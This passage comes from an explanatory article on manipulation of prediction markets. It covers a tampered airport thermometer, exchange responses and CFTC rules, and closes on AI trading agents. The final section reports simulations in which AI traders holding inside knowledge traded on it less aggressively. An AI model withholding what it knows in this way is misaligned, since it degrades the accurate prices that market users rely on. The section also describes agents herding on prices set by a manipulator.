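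The remedy for the Paris contract was weaker. Polymarket switched to a sensor at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, so the bet still depends on one device. If it had used the median of several sensors, a cheat would have had to tamper with more than half of them. Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, arranged in August to settle some of its weather contracts with data from The Weather Company, according to *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026).

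US law forbids exchanges to list contracts that are "readily susceptible to manipulation". However, an exchange can certify its own contracts (Greenberg Traurig, *CFTC Regulatory Developments on Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*). That leaves the judgement to a company that earns money from trading, much as bond issuers chose and paid their own rating agencies. In March 2026, staff at the regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), drew attention to contracts that depend on one person, such as a referee, or a small group (Mondaq, *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*).

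A political candidate can bet on an outcome and then help bring it about. Kalshi banned and fined a handful of candidates in April for betting on themselves. NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) reports that by late October, Polymarket had investigated dozens of bets on the midterm elections and referred at least two cases to the CFTC.

From 29 January 2027, a new CFTC rule will also require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This should make it easier to find a trader who can influence the result. It would have helped less in the thermometer case, since that bet took place on Polymarket's overseas exchange, which the CFTC doesn't supervise. In July, France's gambling regulator instead ordered internet providers to block Polymarket (Mamudi (2026), in *France blocks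 Polymarket citing weak integrity*).

### AI traders

Bots that look for mispriced contracts already did much of the trading on Manifold, yet the small price distortions that Rasooly and Rozzi introduced in their experiment lasted for weeks. The experiment didn't compare markets with and without bots, so it doesn't show whether prices would have recovered even more slowly without them.

More capable AI traders could make it much cheaper to correct distorted prices. In the earlier example, research cost $190 and only two traders found it worthwhile. If an AI agent could do the same research for $20, twelve agents could cover their costs, and the price would remove 92% of the uncertainty instead of 67%. Small markets that nobody now watches might become hard to distort.

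That calculation assumes that each agent discovers the truth. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that leading models' forecasting errors are strongly correlated, so a dozen agents built on such models might all be wrong together. They would then push the price towards their shared error, and a person who knew better would need enough money to bet against all of them. AI traders may also hold back from using what they know. In simulations by the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, learning programs with inside knowledge came to trade on it less aggressively, which made prices less accurate.

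Another danger is that AI agents will learn from the price they are supposed to correct. An agent that searches the web for evidence about a drug will probably find the market's forecast and give it some weight. If thousands of agents do this, they can all mistake a price rise caused by a manipulator for news, and few will sell. Developers could reduce this risk by having each agent settle on a forecast before it sees the price.
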